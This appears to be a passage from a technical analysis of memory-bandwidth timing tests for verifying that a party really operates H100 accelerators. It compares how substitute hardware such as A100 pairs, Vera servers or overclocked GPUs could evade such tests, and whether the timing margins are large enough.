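Two 80 GB A100s can each hold a full copy of the data and run half of the chains, with no traffic between them. Together they read at 4.1 TB/s, so they would finish in 0.8 times the H100's time, or in about the same time as the H100 if the number of chains is at its minimum. The pair costs $9,000 at Kryptex's lower price, less than half as much as an H100, and the same as an H100 at the higher price. Three Vera servers could use the same method.

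| Responder | Least time in the combined test (H100 = 1) | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One Xeon 8360Y | 17 | random reads from DDR4 |
| Four RTX 4090s | 9.8 | PCIe 4.0 |
| Accelerator that stores half | 8.5 | recomputation |
| Three RTX 5090s | 5.8 | PCIe 5.0 |
| One Vera | 2.8 | DRAM bandwidth |
| 160 Groq 3 chips | 2.8 | transfers, at 1 µs each |
| One A100 | 1.6 to 1.8 | HBM bandwidth |
| Three Veras, a full copy each | 0.9 | DRAM bandwidth |
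| Two A100s, a full copy each | 0.8 to 1 | HBM bandwidth or latency |

The higher figure for one A100 comes from NVIDIA's measurements of 8-byte reads, in which the H100 outperforms the A100 by slightly more than the ratio of their bandwidths. The times for the Veras assume that their processors can keep up with the mixing.

To stop responders from using copies, the chains would have to depend on each other. They could, for example, exchange parts of their states every ten steps, or about every 3.5 microseconds. If each exchange took two A100s 1 microsecond, the exchanges would lengthen their run by more than a quarter of the H100's total time. But the H100 would also have to synchronise all its multiprocessors every ten steps, which might slow it just as much. The verifier could also no longer save compute by recomputing only 20 chains, because those chains would depend on the others.

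### Whether the margins are large enough

For substitutes other than HBM accelerators and groups of servers, the margins look large. A single A100 would answer about 1.7 seconds late, far longer than any ordinary network delay. Small irregularities in memory timing also average out. Finn found that about 2% of reads on the RTX 4090 take up to 210 nanoseconds longer because the memory is refreshing its cells. Over the millions of steps in a chain, these delays would vary the total time by a fraction of a millisecond.

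Cankaya gives another reason to accept imperfect tests. A government or company that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. The verifier can repeat the test at random times, and a substitute that is 60% too slow will be late every time.

The ratio of 1.6 overstates how secure the margin is against a single A100, because the deadline has to be long enough for the slowest honest H100. How much H100s differ from one another in such a test is unknown, but software and configuration can have a large effect. The GH200 that Graddon and colleagues tested reached 3,165 GB/s, which is 79% of the 4,023 GB/s peak NVIDIA gives for the version with 96 GB of HBM3, and well below the 91% assumed above. On the newer GB200, their program for copying data ran 25% slower than their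 array calculation. A verifier therefore has to measure honest chips with the exact program it will use in the test.

A cheat can also speed up its memory. The RTX 3090 reached 105 MH/s on Ethash without tuning, but GPU-Monkey's *KFA2 GeForce RTX 3090 HOF in Crypto-Mining Ethereum Hashrate (MH/s)* gives 128 MH/s with moderate overclocking, an increase of 22%. Suppose someone could do the same with an A100, and some honest H100s reached only 79% of their specified bandwidth:

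| | Normal case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Honest H100, 100 passes | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |
| One A100, 100 passes | 4.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Even in the unfavourable case, the two differ by half a second, which a verifier can measure. But a deadline in that gap would have to be within 18% of the slowest honest time, and any further variation would produce false alarms. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures, so some honest accelerators will occasionally give late or wrong answers. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. As with the residency test, the verifier should wait for several late answers and then inspect the machine.

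The margins matter more to a government that counts thousands of H100s than to a buyer who rents one. A dishonest rental company gains little by substituting two A100s that together cost about as much as the H100 it advertises, although the fraud might be profitable if the A100s cost $4,500 each. A state that wants its real H100s elsewhere could accept the expense at either price. It might not need substitutes, since a deadline 10% above 2.6 seconds leaves enough time to forward the challenge to a real H100 on the other side of the world, which no memory test can prevent by itself.
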